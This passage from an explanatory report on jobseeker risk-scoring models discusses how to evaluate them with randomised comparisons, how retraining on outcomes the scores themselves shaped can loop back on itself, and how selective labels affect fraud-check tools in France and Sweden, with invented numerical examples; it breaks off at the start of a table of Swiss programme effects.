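An agency can introduce the score at different offices on different dates, in random order. Each month, it can then compare outcomes at offices that have started using the score with outcomes at offices that are still waiting. This measures the total effect of introducing the score, provided that waiting offices do not change their behaviour early and that jobseekers in one area do not take jobs from those in another. The second condition is doubtful, because the Dutch advice to jobseekers seems to have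 led them to take some jobs that other people would have got.

A staggered start also allows a comparison only until the last office starts using the score, so an agency that wants to measure unemployment after a year has to keep some offices waiting for more than a year. If managers choose the order themselves, the keenest usually go first, and their offices' results may be due more to the managers than to the score.

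A permanent comparison group avoids the time limit. The agency computes a score for everyone but hides it from caseworkers for a randomly chosen tenth of jobseekers, so caseworkers handle them as they did before. The difference in outcomes between this tenth and everyone else is the effect of using the score. The agency can also check the hidden scores against outcomes they did not influence, although those outcomes still depend on the help caseworkers gave.

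This comparison fails if the two groups affect each other. If all clients share the same pool of places, high scorers may take places that would otherwise have gone to clients whose scores are hidden, so the agency should reserve places for each group in proportion to its size. Caseworkers with clients in both groups may also neglect some to spend more time on others, as could have happened in Fribourg. The comparison is less precise if the agency hides fewer scores. To detect the 2.5-point difference between placing by score and splitting the places evenly, it needs about 12,000 registrations if it hides half the scores and 33,000 if it hides a tenth.

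Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising which caregivers can see the forecasts. Each caseworker in an employment service would then treat all clients the same way, which solves the problem of divided attention. The trial must be larger, though, because clients of the same caseworker tend to have similar results. If each caseworker has m clients and the correlation between their results is r, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many people. With 50 clients per caseworker and a correlation of only 0.02, the number roughly doubles, from 5,960 to about 11,800 clients in each arm.

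### What can an agency learn from its records alone?

All of these comparisons depend on good records. For each jobseeker, the agency should store the score, the model version, the data used to calculate the score, the help offered, the help taken up and the dates. If the agency used a lottery, it should also store the person's odds. Wisconsin stored its scores but not what the schools did, and other agencies keep only the outcome and the programme.

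Even a complete log may not reveal the effect of the score. In the jobseeker example, suppose the agency has always given its 500 places to the higher-risk half, and the log shows that 45% of high scorers and 30% of low scorers became long-term unemployed. The places may have cut the high scorers' risk from 60% to 45%, or they may have had no effect. Both explanations fit the log, and more records of the same kind would not help the agency choose between them.

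Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) proved a general version of this in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. They assume that a person's outcome depends on the person's features and on the prediction, and they ask what the outcome would have been with a different prediction. If the model always gives the same prediction to people with the same features, nobody with those features ever received a different one, so the question cannot be answered from the data without further assumptions.

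Ignoring the effect of predictions on outcomes leads to extra error when an agency changes its model. In the simplest case, raising the prediction by one unit changes the outcome by α. An analyst who learns from data collected under one model and applies the result under another then makes an extra error proportional to α² times the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. Old records therefore become less useful as the new scores differ more from the old ones.

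Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found three situations in which an analyst can recover the effect by treating the old prediction as one more input.

- **Random predictions.** Some organisations add noise to predictions to protect privacy. People with the same features then receive different predictions, and the analyst can compare them. This works only for new scores that were also possible under the old system.
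- **A complicated model in a simpler world.** Suppose that a feature x affects the outcome only in a straight line, but the model's formula also contains x². Any curve in the outcomes must then have come from the predictions.
- **Predictions in categories.** If the model sorts people into groups, outcomes may jump where the category changes, as in a regression discontinuity. The analyst can extend the result to people far from the boundary only by assuming that the category's effect does not vary with their features.

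The second route looks risky for jobseeker scores. The agency fitted the model to real outcomes, so a curve in the model is likely to reflect a real curve in people's chances of finding work. An analyst who assumed otherwise would mistake that real curve for an effect of the score.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested their approach on census data with simulated effects. When the predictions contained no randomness or other usable variation, using them as an input made forecasts under a new model less accurate than leaving them out. A small amount of noise in the predictions solved the problem. The researchers recommend changing a deployed model in small steps, because the evidence is weakest for scores very different from the old ones.

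The method also assumes that one person's prediction does not affect anybody else, and that predictions do not change people's features. The first assumption fails whenever jobseekers compete for places. The second fails when a score prolongs someone's unemployment and the agency uses that long spell to calculate their next score. This problem grows if the agency keeps retraining the model on its own results.

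An agency can randomise its decisions instead of its scores if the scores affect outcomes only through those decisions. A lottery for programme places would then be enough. It would not have been enough in Fribourg, because the forecasts seem to have changed how caseworkers treated people without changing who went on a programme.

Caseworkers sometimes depart from the score, often for reasons that the log does not contain. The people they send on a programme may therefore have had better or worse prospects from the start, so a difference in outcomes between them and others with the same score may not be due to the programme.

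### Is it fair to draw lots for help?

The usual objection is that an agency should not refuse help to someone in need for the sake of an experiment. Wilder and Welle accept that officials may be justified in not wanting to turn high-risk people away from a service that might benefit them. Even a lottery that preserves 90% of the targeting misses some people in serious need whom a strict ranking would have reached.

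The agency already refuses people. With 500 places for 1,000 jobseekers, 500 go without under any rule, and the lottery changes only who they are. A strict ranking is also less principled than it looks near the cut-off, because which side a person falls on can depend on the modeller's choice between two equally good models, as in the German data.

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) go further and argue that fairness itself often requires a lottery. They rely on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that a person has a claim to something if fairness requires that they have it. If two people have equal claims to one place, they should have equal chances of getting it. Broome argues that it would then be odd if someone with a very slightly weaker claim had no chance at all, so he proposes a lottery in which people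 with stronger claims have better odds. If risk measured the strength of a claim, two jobseekers with risks of 60% and 30% would have chances of two thirds and one third.

Jain and colleagues add that predictions are uncertain, and that an agency using a strict ranking can turn down the same people again and again. Jobseekers face this risk when one refusal worsens the score used for the next decision. A lottery gives them another chance at each decision.

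Broome's argument supports a much wider lottery than an evaluation needs. If the agency gave two thirds of its 500 places to the higher-risk half and one third to the others, about 392 people would become long-term unemployed, compared with 380 under the narrow lottery and 375 under a strict ranking. Someone who thinks the agency's job is to prevent unemployment could reasonably reject the wide lottery and accept the narrow one.

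The scarcity argument holds only where places are scarce. If an agency leaves spare places empty to create a comparison group, it is withholding help it could have given. The argument is also weak where good evidence already shows that the programme works for people in the band, or where the law entitles them to it. In a compulsory programme like Kentucky's, the people selected by the draw may be the ones who object.

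Doing without a lottery can also leave more people in long-term unemployment if the agency does not know whom its places help most. In the invented example, the narrow lottery would need about 2,800 people in the band, or 13,900 registrations, to detect the difference between the two groups' treatment effects with the same error rates as before. Over those registrations, it would leave about 70 more people in long-term unemployment than the best policy would. An agency that guessed wrong and gave every place to the lower-risk half would leave about 700 more than the best policy over the same number of registrations, and its AUC would be higher.

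## What happens when the model is retrained on outcomes it has shaped?

Agencies update their models from time to time, as Sweden's employment service did in April 2023. The records available for an update include people whose outcomes the old model helped to change. A single deployment can make a score look more or less accurate than before. Retraining builds the changed outcomes into a new model, whose scores change outcomes again. Over many rounds, the scores may settle or swing back and forth forever. Even if they settle and match what happens to people, unemployment can be much higher than it needs to be.

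### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of this process. An ordinary machine-learning problem has one fixed source of data, and the best model is the one with the smallest average error on it. In *Performative Prediction*, the data depend on the model. θ is the set of numbers that define a model, such as the weights in a logistic regression, and D(θ) is the data that arise once somebody uses that model. The paper calls D the distribution map. For an employment service, D(θ) describes the features and outcomes of the people who register while the service is using model θ.

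The performative risk of a model is its average error on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over records z from D(θ)

Here z is one person's record, and the loss ℓ measures how wrong the model is about that record. The model appears twice in the formula because it affects both the predictions and the outcomes.

Retraining takes account of only one of these effects. The agency uses model θₜ, collects the data D(θₜ), and chooses the next model as if those data would stay the same:

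θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the smallest average of ℓ(z; θ) over records z from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the outcomes it has shaped returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is much easier to check. An agency can retrain on its current records and see whether the model changes. To check optimality, it would have to know how each alternative model would perform on the data that alternative would produce, and the agency's records do not contain those data.

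### Two examples with a single score

Suppose a model gives everyone in a group the same score s. The outcome is 1 for a person who becomes long-term unemployed and 0 for anyone else, and the loss is the squared difference between score and outcome. The best-fitting score is the group's latest rate of long-term unemployment, so that rate becomes the next score.

In the self-defeating example, the agency gives programme places to a share s of the group, and a place cuts a person's risk from 60% to 20%, so the group's actual rate is 0.6 − 0.4s. The first score is 60% because it is based on records from before anyone had a place.

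In the self-fulfilling example, the agency regards high scorers as a poor investment, so it gives places to a share 1 − s of jobseekers with score s. A place cuts the risk from 80% to 30%, so the actual rate is 0.3 + 0.5s. The first score is 40%. These numbers are invented.

| Round | Self-defeating: score | Self-defeating: actual rate | Self-fulfilling: score | Self-fulfilling: actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
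| 1 | 60.0% | 36.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 36.0% | 45.6% | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| 3 | 45.6% | 41.8% | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| 4 | 41.8% | 43.3% | 57.5% | 58.8% |
| After many rounds | 42.9% | 42.9% | 60.0% | 60.0% |

The self-defeating score overshoots in both directions, though each swing is smaller than the last. When the score is 60%, the group gets so many places that its rate drops to 36%. Retraining then lowers the score to 36%, and the group gets so few places that its rate goes back up. The self-fulfilling score climbs steadily, because every rise in the score takes places away from the group.

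The self-fulfilling score is stable and perfectly calibrated at 60%. But only 40% of the group have places, and if everyone had one, the rate would be 30%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data that reach the agency never contradict the model.

An agency might hope to do better by looking for the score with the least error. If the actual rate is r, the expected squared error is

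r(1 − s)² + (1 − r)s²

In the self-fulfilling example, the error is 0.30 − 0.10s. It is lowest at s = 1, where nobody gets a place and 80% of the group become long-term unemployed.

| Example | Score | Share with a place | Long-term unemployed | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-defeating | 0% | 0% | 60% | 0.600 |
| Self-defeating, stable | 42.9% | 42.9% | 42.9% | 0.245 |
| Self-defeating, least error | 44.4% | 44.4% | 42.2% | 0.244 |
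| Self-defeating | 100% | 100% | 20% | 0.800 |
| Self-fulfilling | 0% | 100% | 30% | 0.300 |
| Self-fulfilling, stable | 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.240 |
| Self-fulfilling, least error | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.200 |

In both examples, unemployment is lowest at the score with the largest error. So neither stability nor accuracy shows that people are doing well.

In the self-fulfilling example, a score of 100% has the least error once it is in use, because it makes the group's outcomes easier to predict, an effect Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. On the outcomes that a score of 60% produces, a score of 100% has an error of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the score of 60%. But once the agency uses the score of 100%, the group loses its remaining places and the error falls to 0.20. Retraining would never arrive at this score, because it evaluates each candidate on current data. An agency could find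 it by trying out several models and keeping the one with the smallest error in use, unless it scored its forecasts in a way that removed the reward for steering.

The number of places varies in these two examples, so some of the difference in unemployment comes from the amount of help. The conclusion also holds when the number of places is fixed. In the earlier example of 1,000 jobseekers and 500 places, if the agency always gives the places to the half with the higher scores, the retrained scores settle at 45% and 30%, and 375 people become long-term unemployed. If it always gives them to the half with the lower scores, the retrained scores settle at 60% and 25%, and 425 people become long-term unemployed. Both pairs of scores are stable and perfectly calibrated. The policy that leaves more people unemployed has the lower average squared error, at 0.214 compared with 0.229.

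The model with the least error can also exaggerate differences between people. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and their formula also applies to two groups of jobseekers. Suppose the groups' rates would be 60% and 40% if the scores had no influence, and each score moves its group's rate further from 50% by a fifth of the score's own distance from 50%. The stable scores are 62.5% and 37.5%. The scores with the least error are 66.7% and 33.3%, although the actual rates would then be only 63.3% and 36.7%. Exaggerated scores reduce error because they push the groups' rates further apart, which makes outcomes easier to predict.

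### When does retraining settle?

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can change for a given change in the model. The "earth mover's distance" measures the change in the data by how much of it has to move and how far. The strong convexity, γ, is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards as the model moves away from the best fit. The smoothness, β, is a maximum for how fast the slope of the loss can change when the model or a record changes. If γ is large and β is small, new data move the best-fitting model only a little.

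The proof compares two models before and after a round of retraining. If the models differ by d, the data they produce differ by at most εd, and new models fitted to the two sets of data differ by at most (β/γ)εd. Each round therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks towards zero if εβ/γ is below 1.

For a single score with squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition requires a sensitivity below 1. The sensitivity is 0.4 in the self-defeating example and 0.5 in the self-fulfilling one, and each round of retraining shrinks the gap between the score and its final value to that fraction of its previous size. If the actual rate were 1 − s, the sensitivity would be exactly 1. A score of 30% would then lead to a rate of 70%, and retraining would alternate between the two indefinitely, although a score of 50% would be stable. Perdomo, Zrnic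 and colleagues proved that if any one of their conditions fails, retraining never settles in some cases.

They also proved that the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in a record. In the self-fulfilling example this limit is 0.5, half the range of possible scores, and the actual distance is 0.4. The limit only shows how close a stable model is to the one with the least error, so it doesn't help an agency whose least-error model goes with 80% unemployment.

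Real programmes have much smaller effects than the ones in these examples. Eppel and colleagues estimated that most of the Austrian programmes they studied raised employment by 2 to 7 percentage points. If a programme place cut long-term unemployment by 7 points and the agency varied the number of places in proportion to the score, the sensitivity would be 0.07. One retraining would then remove 93% of the gap. An agency with a gradual rule and programmes with modest effects has little reason to worry that retraining will widen the gap.

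### Cut-offs

Agencies rarely use gradual rules. Suppose an agency gives places to a group if its score is at least 50% and gives it none otherwise. The higher-risk group from the example of 1,000 jobseekers has a 60% risk without places and a 45% risk with them. When the model scores the group at 60%, the agency gives it places and its rate falls to 45%. The retrained model then scores it at 45%, so the agency withdraws the places and the rate returns to 60%. The group gains and loses its places in alternate rounds, though nothing about its members has changed.

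No score is stable here, because any score of 50% or more produces a rate of 45% and any lower score produces a rate of 60%. The programme's effect is only 15 points, but near the cut-off a tiny change in the score can produce the full effect, so the rate's sensitivity to the score has no limit. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give a more extreme example in which the outcome jumps between 0 and 1.

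Economists noticed the importance of such jumps long before machine learning. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because a published forecast changes what people do. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecast can allow for its own effect if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. The argument can be drawn in a square, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting outcome on the vertical axis. An unbroken curve from the left side to the right must touch the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome. A cut-off breaks the curve, which can then jump over the diagonal, so that no forecast equals its outcome.

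A real model covers many kinds of people, and a cut-off causes this trouble only for those whose risk is above the cut-off without help and below it with help. This group could still be sizeable, because agencies set cut-offs where they have to make close decisions.

The convergence theorem also does not cover many of the models that employment services use. Logistic regression, the most common type, does not have a strongly convex loss unless the modeller adds a penalty for large weights. The theorem does not apply to random forests like the Flemish one because they are not defined by weights that can change smoothly. It also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which is untrue if the economy changes or if one long spell of unemployment makes the next more likely.

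### Random choice among several models

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, get stability without these conditions by using a mixture of models. The agency keeps several models and picks one at random each time it scores somebody. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. They use a mixture because a single stable model may not exist. Even if one does, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) proved that when predictions have strong effects, finding it is in general one of a class of problems with no known fast method.

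Farina and Perdomo's result concerns algorithms that repeatedly update a model as data arrive. The regret of such an algorithm is its total loss so far minus the total loss of the best single model, chosen with hindsight. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its average regret per round shrinks to zero whatever the data. Farina and Perdomo proved that if an agency runs a no-regret algorithm for T rounds and then picks at random among the T models it has used, the mixture is stable to within the average regret. The proof requires the loss to be bounded but assumes nothing about how people respond to predictions.

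The proof is short because it relies mostly on the no-regret guarantee. That guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees each model and then chooses the worst possible data, so it also holds when the data are jobseekers' reactions to the model. The only other source of error is random variation in which records appear, and this averages out to zero.

Retraining on all past records, instead of only the latest batch, is a no-regret algorithm when the loss is strongly convex. In the cut-off example, if the agency starts with a score of 60% and then uses the average of all the rates it has seen since, the next scores are 45%, 52.5%, 50%, 48.8%, 51% and 50%, and they then stay close to 50%. The group gets places in about two rounds out of three, and its average rate is 50%. No fixed score would have fitted that history noticeably better.

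This makes the scores steadier but does not give the group its best outcome, because its rate would be 45% if it got places every time. Farina and Perdomo distinguish stability from optimality and cite worst cases in which the stable solution has the highest performative risk.

The guarantee also takes many retrainings to become useful. For a single score with squared error, their bound on the average regret is (1 + ln T)/T. After ten yearly retrainings the bound is 0.33, which is uninformative because always predicting 50% has an error of only 0.25. After 100 retrainings it is 0.056. An agency that waits a year for each outcome cannot count on retraining that many times, although the scores in the example settled much faster than the bound guarantees. Farina and Perdomo have also worked on methods that need fewer deployments.

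They extend the result to data that depend on every earlier model. This covers jobseekers whose new risk score is higher because of a long spell of unemployment that an old score may have helped cause. But the extended guarantee compares the models the agency used with a fixed alternative on the data that actually occurred. It does not account for the different histories that a different model would have produced.

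Choosing at random among models can also help the agency learn from the results. If the models' scores for a person fall on different sides of a cut-off, chance decides whether that person gets a place, as in a lottery.

### Learning from a pilot

Agencies often try a model in a few offices before using it everywhere. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask how much an agency can learn from such a sample once the model has begun to change it. In one of their examples, the German employment service tests a model in Bavaria and then extends it to the whole country.

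Rodemann and colleagues prove upper limits on the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a model's error in the population and its error on the sample. In ordinary statistics this gap shrinks as the sample grows. Their limits include an extra term that grows with the share of the sample whose records changed after the predictions went out. A larger sample does not remove that term unless the share also shrinks. They call this a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. If a job centre helps more of its clients, it has a weaker guarantee about how well its model will predict for new ones.

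In the worst case, predictions are self-fulfilling in the pilot offices but self-defeating in the rest of the country. Suppose retraining in the pilot settles on an apparently perfect score of 60%, as in the self-fulfilling example. If the other offices behave as in the self-defeating example, the same score will produce a rate of 36% there, and the forecast will be 24 points too high.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate their limits on the generalisation gap with two calculations using German administrative records. One uses the records as they stand, for 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Fourteen days later, 1,816 of them (3%) had a change in at least one feature the model uses. After retraining on the changed records, the generalisation gap is at most about 0.3 with 95% confidence. Sampling error contributes 0.01 of this limit and the changed records contribute 0.29.

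The gap is measured in logistic loss, where smaller is better. If 15.2% of people become long-term unemployed, as in the records that Bach and colleagues used, a model that gives everyone a score of 15.2% has an average loss of 0.43. A gap of 0.3 would therefore be large, but that is the upper limit, and the true gap may be far smaller. The calculation treats all 1,816 changes as reactions to a model's predictions, although records can change for other reasons. Rodemann and colleagues had no historical predictions to compare the changes with, so they call the exercise an illustration and not an application.

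The other calculation is partly a simulation. It uses a different group of 41,585 people who lost their jobs in 2012 and supposes that an agency sends those with the highest scores on training. Rodemann and colleagues varied the share sent from 1% to 50% and assumed that everyone who was trained found work, though the Austrian programmes were far less effective than that. The limit on the gap rose as the share increased. They point out that the limit would still be valid if the training worked less well, because fewer people's outcomes would change.

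Rodemann and colleagues conclude that predictions become less reliable as more people receive training. Their calculation supports only the narrower claim that the agency can guarantee less about the predictions. The model's actual error might rise, fall or stay the same.

The trade-off also depends on the agency not knowing how its model affected people. Allocating places by lottery also changes outcomes, but it lets the agency measure the effect of the places.

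The paper recommends that an agency with a pilot use the original model outside the sample, and use the later, changed samples only to estimate how many people will respond. This advice and the theory of retraining seem to conflict because they assume different data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues assume the agency collects new data from everyone the model affects, whereas the agency in the pilot keeps retraining on the same sample, which may react differently from the rest of the country.

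### When the agency sees outcomes only for the people it picks

An employment service that allocates programme places can usually find out later whether each jobseeker found work, whether or not they got a place. By contrast, a bank learns whether an applicant will repay a loan only if it lends the money, and an agency that looks for rule-breaking learns the truth only about the people it investigates. Researchers call such records "selective labels", because the outcome, or label, is known only for the people whom the system or its staff selected.

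Retraining cannot correct a mistake about people the agency never checks. Suppose 10% of the people in each of two groups break the rules. The agency checks only ten people from one group and finds no violations, which has a 35% chance of happening (0.9¹⁰). A model fitted to these checks gives that group a score of zero, so the agency sends all its investigators to the other group. It collects no new records on the first group, and every retrained model repeats the score of zero. The model is stable and fits all the data its use produces, but it gives everyone in the first group the wrong score.

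A modeller can do further damage by counting unchecked people as compliant. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 members, one in ten of whom breaks the rules, and the agency checks 900 people in the first group and 100 in the second. It will find about 90 offenders in the first and 10 in the second. If the model counts everyone else as compliant, it will rate the first group as nine times as risky as the second, although the groups differ only in how many people the agency checked.

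The French employment service, France Travail, is testing a model that could have these problems. In July 2026 the campaign group La Quadrature du Net, working with Radio France, revealed an internal document about a tool that selects jobseekers for checks on whether they are meeting their obligations. According to Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l'IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d'emploi* (2026), the service had already tried the tool on 7,000 files. The tool determines who has to justify their job search, but it does not impose penalties itself.

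Leclerc (2026), in *France Travail utilise désormais un algorithme pour noter chaque demandeur d'emploi*, reports that France Travail trained the model on 60,000 past checks. 24matins' *France Travail et l'IA des contrôles, pourquoi le sujet crispe* (2026) lists some of the model's 26 criteria, including education, time on the register, whether the person has put a CV online, and earlier breaches such as a missed appointment. The test covers people who left their last job by mutual agreement with their employer. France Travail is considering producing monthly lists of people to check and extending the model to other groups, which could eventually bring the number of people it covers to more than six million.

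The model's ability to learn who breaks the rules depends on how the service chose those 60,000 people. If it picked them at random from everyone on the register, their results would be a fair guide. If staff chose people they found suspicious, the results reflect the staff's suspicions as well as the jobseekers' conduct, and the model has little evidence about people staff seldom suspected. The problem would get worse if the service retrained the model on checks the model had selected.

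Earlier breaches are a particular concern because people who are checked more often are likely to have more breaches on file than others who have missed just as many appointments or neglected their job search to the same degree. The model then gives them higher scores, which lead to more checks. The same feature feedback loop can raise a jobseeker's risk score after a long spell of unemployment.

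In October 2026, La Quadrature du Net published a document about a second tool, which uses generative AI like ChatGPT for checks on jobseekers, and called for the tool's withdrawal (*France Travail expérimente une IA générative de contrôle*, 2026). If such a tool helped judge whether someone had broken the rules, AI would influence the outcomes in the training records as well as the choice of whom to check.

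Sweden used such a model for longer. From 2013 its Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, gave benefit applicants a fraud risk score, and a high enough score automatically triggered an investigation. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model* reports that Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet examined the system in November 2024. They found that it disproportionately often wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without degrees, and that it was poor at identifying men and rich people who had committed fraud.

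An agency that investigated only the people its model flagged could not discover the second fault from its own results. Its investigators would rarely encounter the rich offenders the model missed, so its records would make it look as if rich people seldom cheat. To detect the fault, someone has to investigate people with low scores or find out about them in some other way.

The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, began an inspection in June 2025 that focused on the model's use in checking claims for the benefit that parents receive when they stay at home with a sick child. The agency withdrew the model during the inspection. IMY closed the case in November 2025 because the model was no longer in use, so it did not have to rule on whether the model was lawful. The agency told Computer Weekly that it had stopped using the model so it could assess whether the model complied with the EU's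 new AI regulation.

One remedy for selective labels is to check some people at random, whatever their scores. In the example of the two groups, 100 random checks in the neglected group would find about ten offenders, for an estimated rate of 10%, give or take 6 points. That would be enough to show that a score of zero was wrong. About 90 people who had done nothing wrong would have to answer questions, though the agency already imposes that burden on innocent people in the group it targets.

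The Swedish agency said it had no plans to bring the model back, partly because employers now send it data on absences. These records can show that a parent who claimed for a day at home with a sick child was actually at work, whether or not a model would have flagged the parent.

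## Should the agency predict who is at risk, or whom its help would change?

A retrained score can match outcomes perfectly and still be a poor guide to who should get help, because it describes how people fare under the agency's current policy. The agency could instead estimate how each person would fare without help, or how much each programme would change that person's chances. The right choice depends on whether the agency wants to help the people with the worst prospects or prevent as much unemployment as it can. In a simulation using Swiss records, matching people to programmes that suited them cut long-term unemployment by more than changing who got priority.

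### Three targets for a prediction

Suppose an agency has three jobseekers, one place on a training course and one place on a job-search course. Each row gives the risk of long-term unemployment for people with the same characteristics as the named jobseeker, and how much each course would change that risk. The numbers are invented.

| Jobseeker | Risk in past records | Risk without help | Change from training | Change from job-search course |
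|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 80% | −3 points | −1 point |
| Ben | 40% | 55% | −15 points | +2 points |
| Carla | 45% | 45% | −4 points | −8 points |

An ordinary model estimates risk from past records, so its estimates reflect the help people received. Ben's estimated risk is low because the agency used to send almost everyone like him on the training course, which worked. The model therefore ranks him below Carla, although he would be worse off than her without help.

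If the agency ranks people by their risk of long-term unemployment without help and lets each take the best course still open, Anna gets the training and Ben gets the job-search course. The expected number of long-term unemployed among the three falls only from 1.80 to 1.79. If the agency instead assigns courses by how much they reduce risk, Ben gets the training, Carla gets the job-search course, and the expected number falls to 1.57. Anna gets neither course, even though her risk is highest, because neither would help her much.

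In *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009) use "profiling" for systems that predict how someone will fare without a programme, and "targeting" for systems that pick the programme with the best predicted result. They consider targeting better where an agency offers very different programmes and where risk is a poor guide to who benefits.

### Estimating the risk without help

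An agency that wants to reach the people at highest risk still has to decide whether it means their risk with help or without it. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) points out that a model fitted to all past records underestimates the risk of people for whom past help worked. If the agency relies on that model, it may withdraw the help that kept their risk down.

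Their remedy is to fit the model only to people who got no help, then apply it to everyone. This requires three assumptions. Helping one person must not affect anyone else's outcome. The records must contain everything that influenced both the decision to help and the outcome. And everyone must have had some chance of getting no help, since the estimate for people like Ben comes entirely from the few such people who got none.

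Checking such a model is difficult because nobody knows how the people who got help would have fared without it. If the agency compares the forecasts with actual outcomes, a correct model will seem to exaggerate the risk of everyone who benefited from help. Coston and colleagues instead estimate the rate without help as the average, over everybody, of

m(x) + (u / q(x)) × (y − m(x))

Here m(x) is the predicted risk without help for a person with features x, and q(x) is the probability that such a person gets no help. The outcome y is 1 if the person becomes long-term unemployed and 0 otherwise, and u is 1 if the person got no help and 0 otherwise.

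Suppose a model predicts a 50% risk without help for each of 100 similar people. Of these, 20 went without help, and 12 of them became long-term unemployed, two more than predicted. Each unhelped person represents five people in the group, so the two extra cases count as ten. Adding these to the 50 cases predicted for the whole group gives an estimated rate of 60%. Statisticians call this method "doubly robust" because the estimate is sound if either the model of risk or the model of who gets help is right.

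Coston and colleagues tested both kinds of model on more than 30,000 calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decided which calls to investigate, and the models predicted whether someone would call about the family again within six months. The ordinary model rated a larger share of the uninvestigated cases as high-risk than of the cases that ended with a child in care. With half of all calls flagged, it would have caught just over half of the cases that ended in care, while the model of risk without an investigation would have caught 73%. This comparison assumes that social workers are good at recognising the most dangerous cases, since nobody could observe the true risk.

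The correction would probably be much smaller for many employment services. In Austria, 3.7% of eligible unemployed people took outside training. If the training cut their risk by 5 percentage points, the average risk in the records would be only 0.2 points below the average risk without training. Recorded risk differs substantially from risk without help only where an agency has helped a large share of some group and the help has worked well.

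### Need or gain?

The case for serving need is that someone with an 80% risk of long-term unemployment has a stronger claim to help than someone with a 45% risk. A long spell may also harm that person more, for example because they have no savings. Estimates of risk are usually more reliable than estimates of gain, because the records show how each person fared under only one option. And people like Anna may gain little because the agency offers nothing designed for them.

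The argument for giving training places to the people they would help most is that a place does not meet Anna's need if it barely improves her chances. The agency would have to value a one-point cut in her risk more than five times as highly as a one-point cut in Ben's to justify giving her the place instead of him. Someone who gives great weight to the worst-off might accept that, but would have a better reason to look for a programme that works for her.

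In some other fields, the people in greatest need are not the ones who gain most from help. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) studied cash transfers in Kenya and found that choosing recipients by deprivation alone was unattractive unless the planner's preferences were extremely redistributive. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) tested reminders to renew financial aid applications in an experiment with more than 53,000 American college students. According to Stanford's business school, the reminders worked best on students with a middling chance of applying and worst on those least likely to apply.

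Cash and reminders differ greatly from job training, so these results do not show which jobseekers gain most from it. The Kentucky experiment found little sign that effects varied with the score. In Austria, some programmes helped the low group more than the middle group, while outside training helped it less. An employment service therefore has to measure the effects of its own programmes. It can then combine the two aims by giving extra weight to gains for people in greater need.

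### Forecasting a policy's results from old records

An agency that knows roughly what each programme does for each kind of person can estimate the results of a new policy before using it. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, proved that, under certain assumptions, the future rate of long-term unemployment in a group a, such as women, is the sum over all kinds of people x and all options d of

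P(Y = 1 | a, x, d) × P(x | a) × Q(d | a, x)

The three factors are the past rate of long-term unemployment among people of a given kind who got a given option, the share of the group who are that kind of person, and the probability that they would get that option under the new policy. The agency can estimate the first two from its records and calculate the third from the proposed rule.

In the lottery records for the example of 1,000 jobseekers, the higher-risk half has a rate of 60% without a place and 45% with one. For the lower-risk half, the rates are 30% and 25%. Giving every place to the lower-risk half will therefore produce an overall rate of 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 25%, or 42.5%, which matches the 425 people in the earlier table.

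The theorem requires five assumptions:

- **Consistency.** The outcome on record for a person is the one that their option produces for them, both before and after the change of policy.
- **No hidden confounding.** Among people with the same recorded features, who got which option had nothing to do with how they would have fared under it.
- **No unprecedented decisions.** The new policy gives an option only to kinds of people who sometimes got it before. Polish labour offices could not have used their records to predict the effect of ordinary training on people in profile III if nobody in that profile had received it.
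- **Stable effects.** Each option works as well for each kind of person under the new policy as it did under the old one.
- **No feedback.** The policy does not change the mix of people who register as unemployed.

Zezulka and Genin admit that the last assumption is strictly false, because what an agency does for people now affects their records when they next lose a job. They hope the effect is small, since far more people are employed than unemployed. That is less reassuring when the same people repeatedly become unemployed, as in the German records that Bach and colleagues used, where the average person had more than two spells of unemployment in seven years.

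### What the Swiss simulation found

Zezulka and Genin applied the theorem to people aged 24 to 55 who were on the Swiss unemployment register in 2003. They kept 64,296 people from the German-speaking cantons and simulated their policies on half, a test set of 32,148. They counted people as long-term unemployed after twelve consecutive months without work, starting when their programme began or, for people who got none, on an estimated start date. The rate was 41.4% overall, 43.6% for women and 39.7% for men.

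The table gives their estimates of what each programme did on average, compared with no programme.

| Programme | People on it in the test set | Change in risk of long-term unemployment |
|---|---|---|
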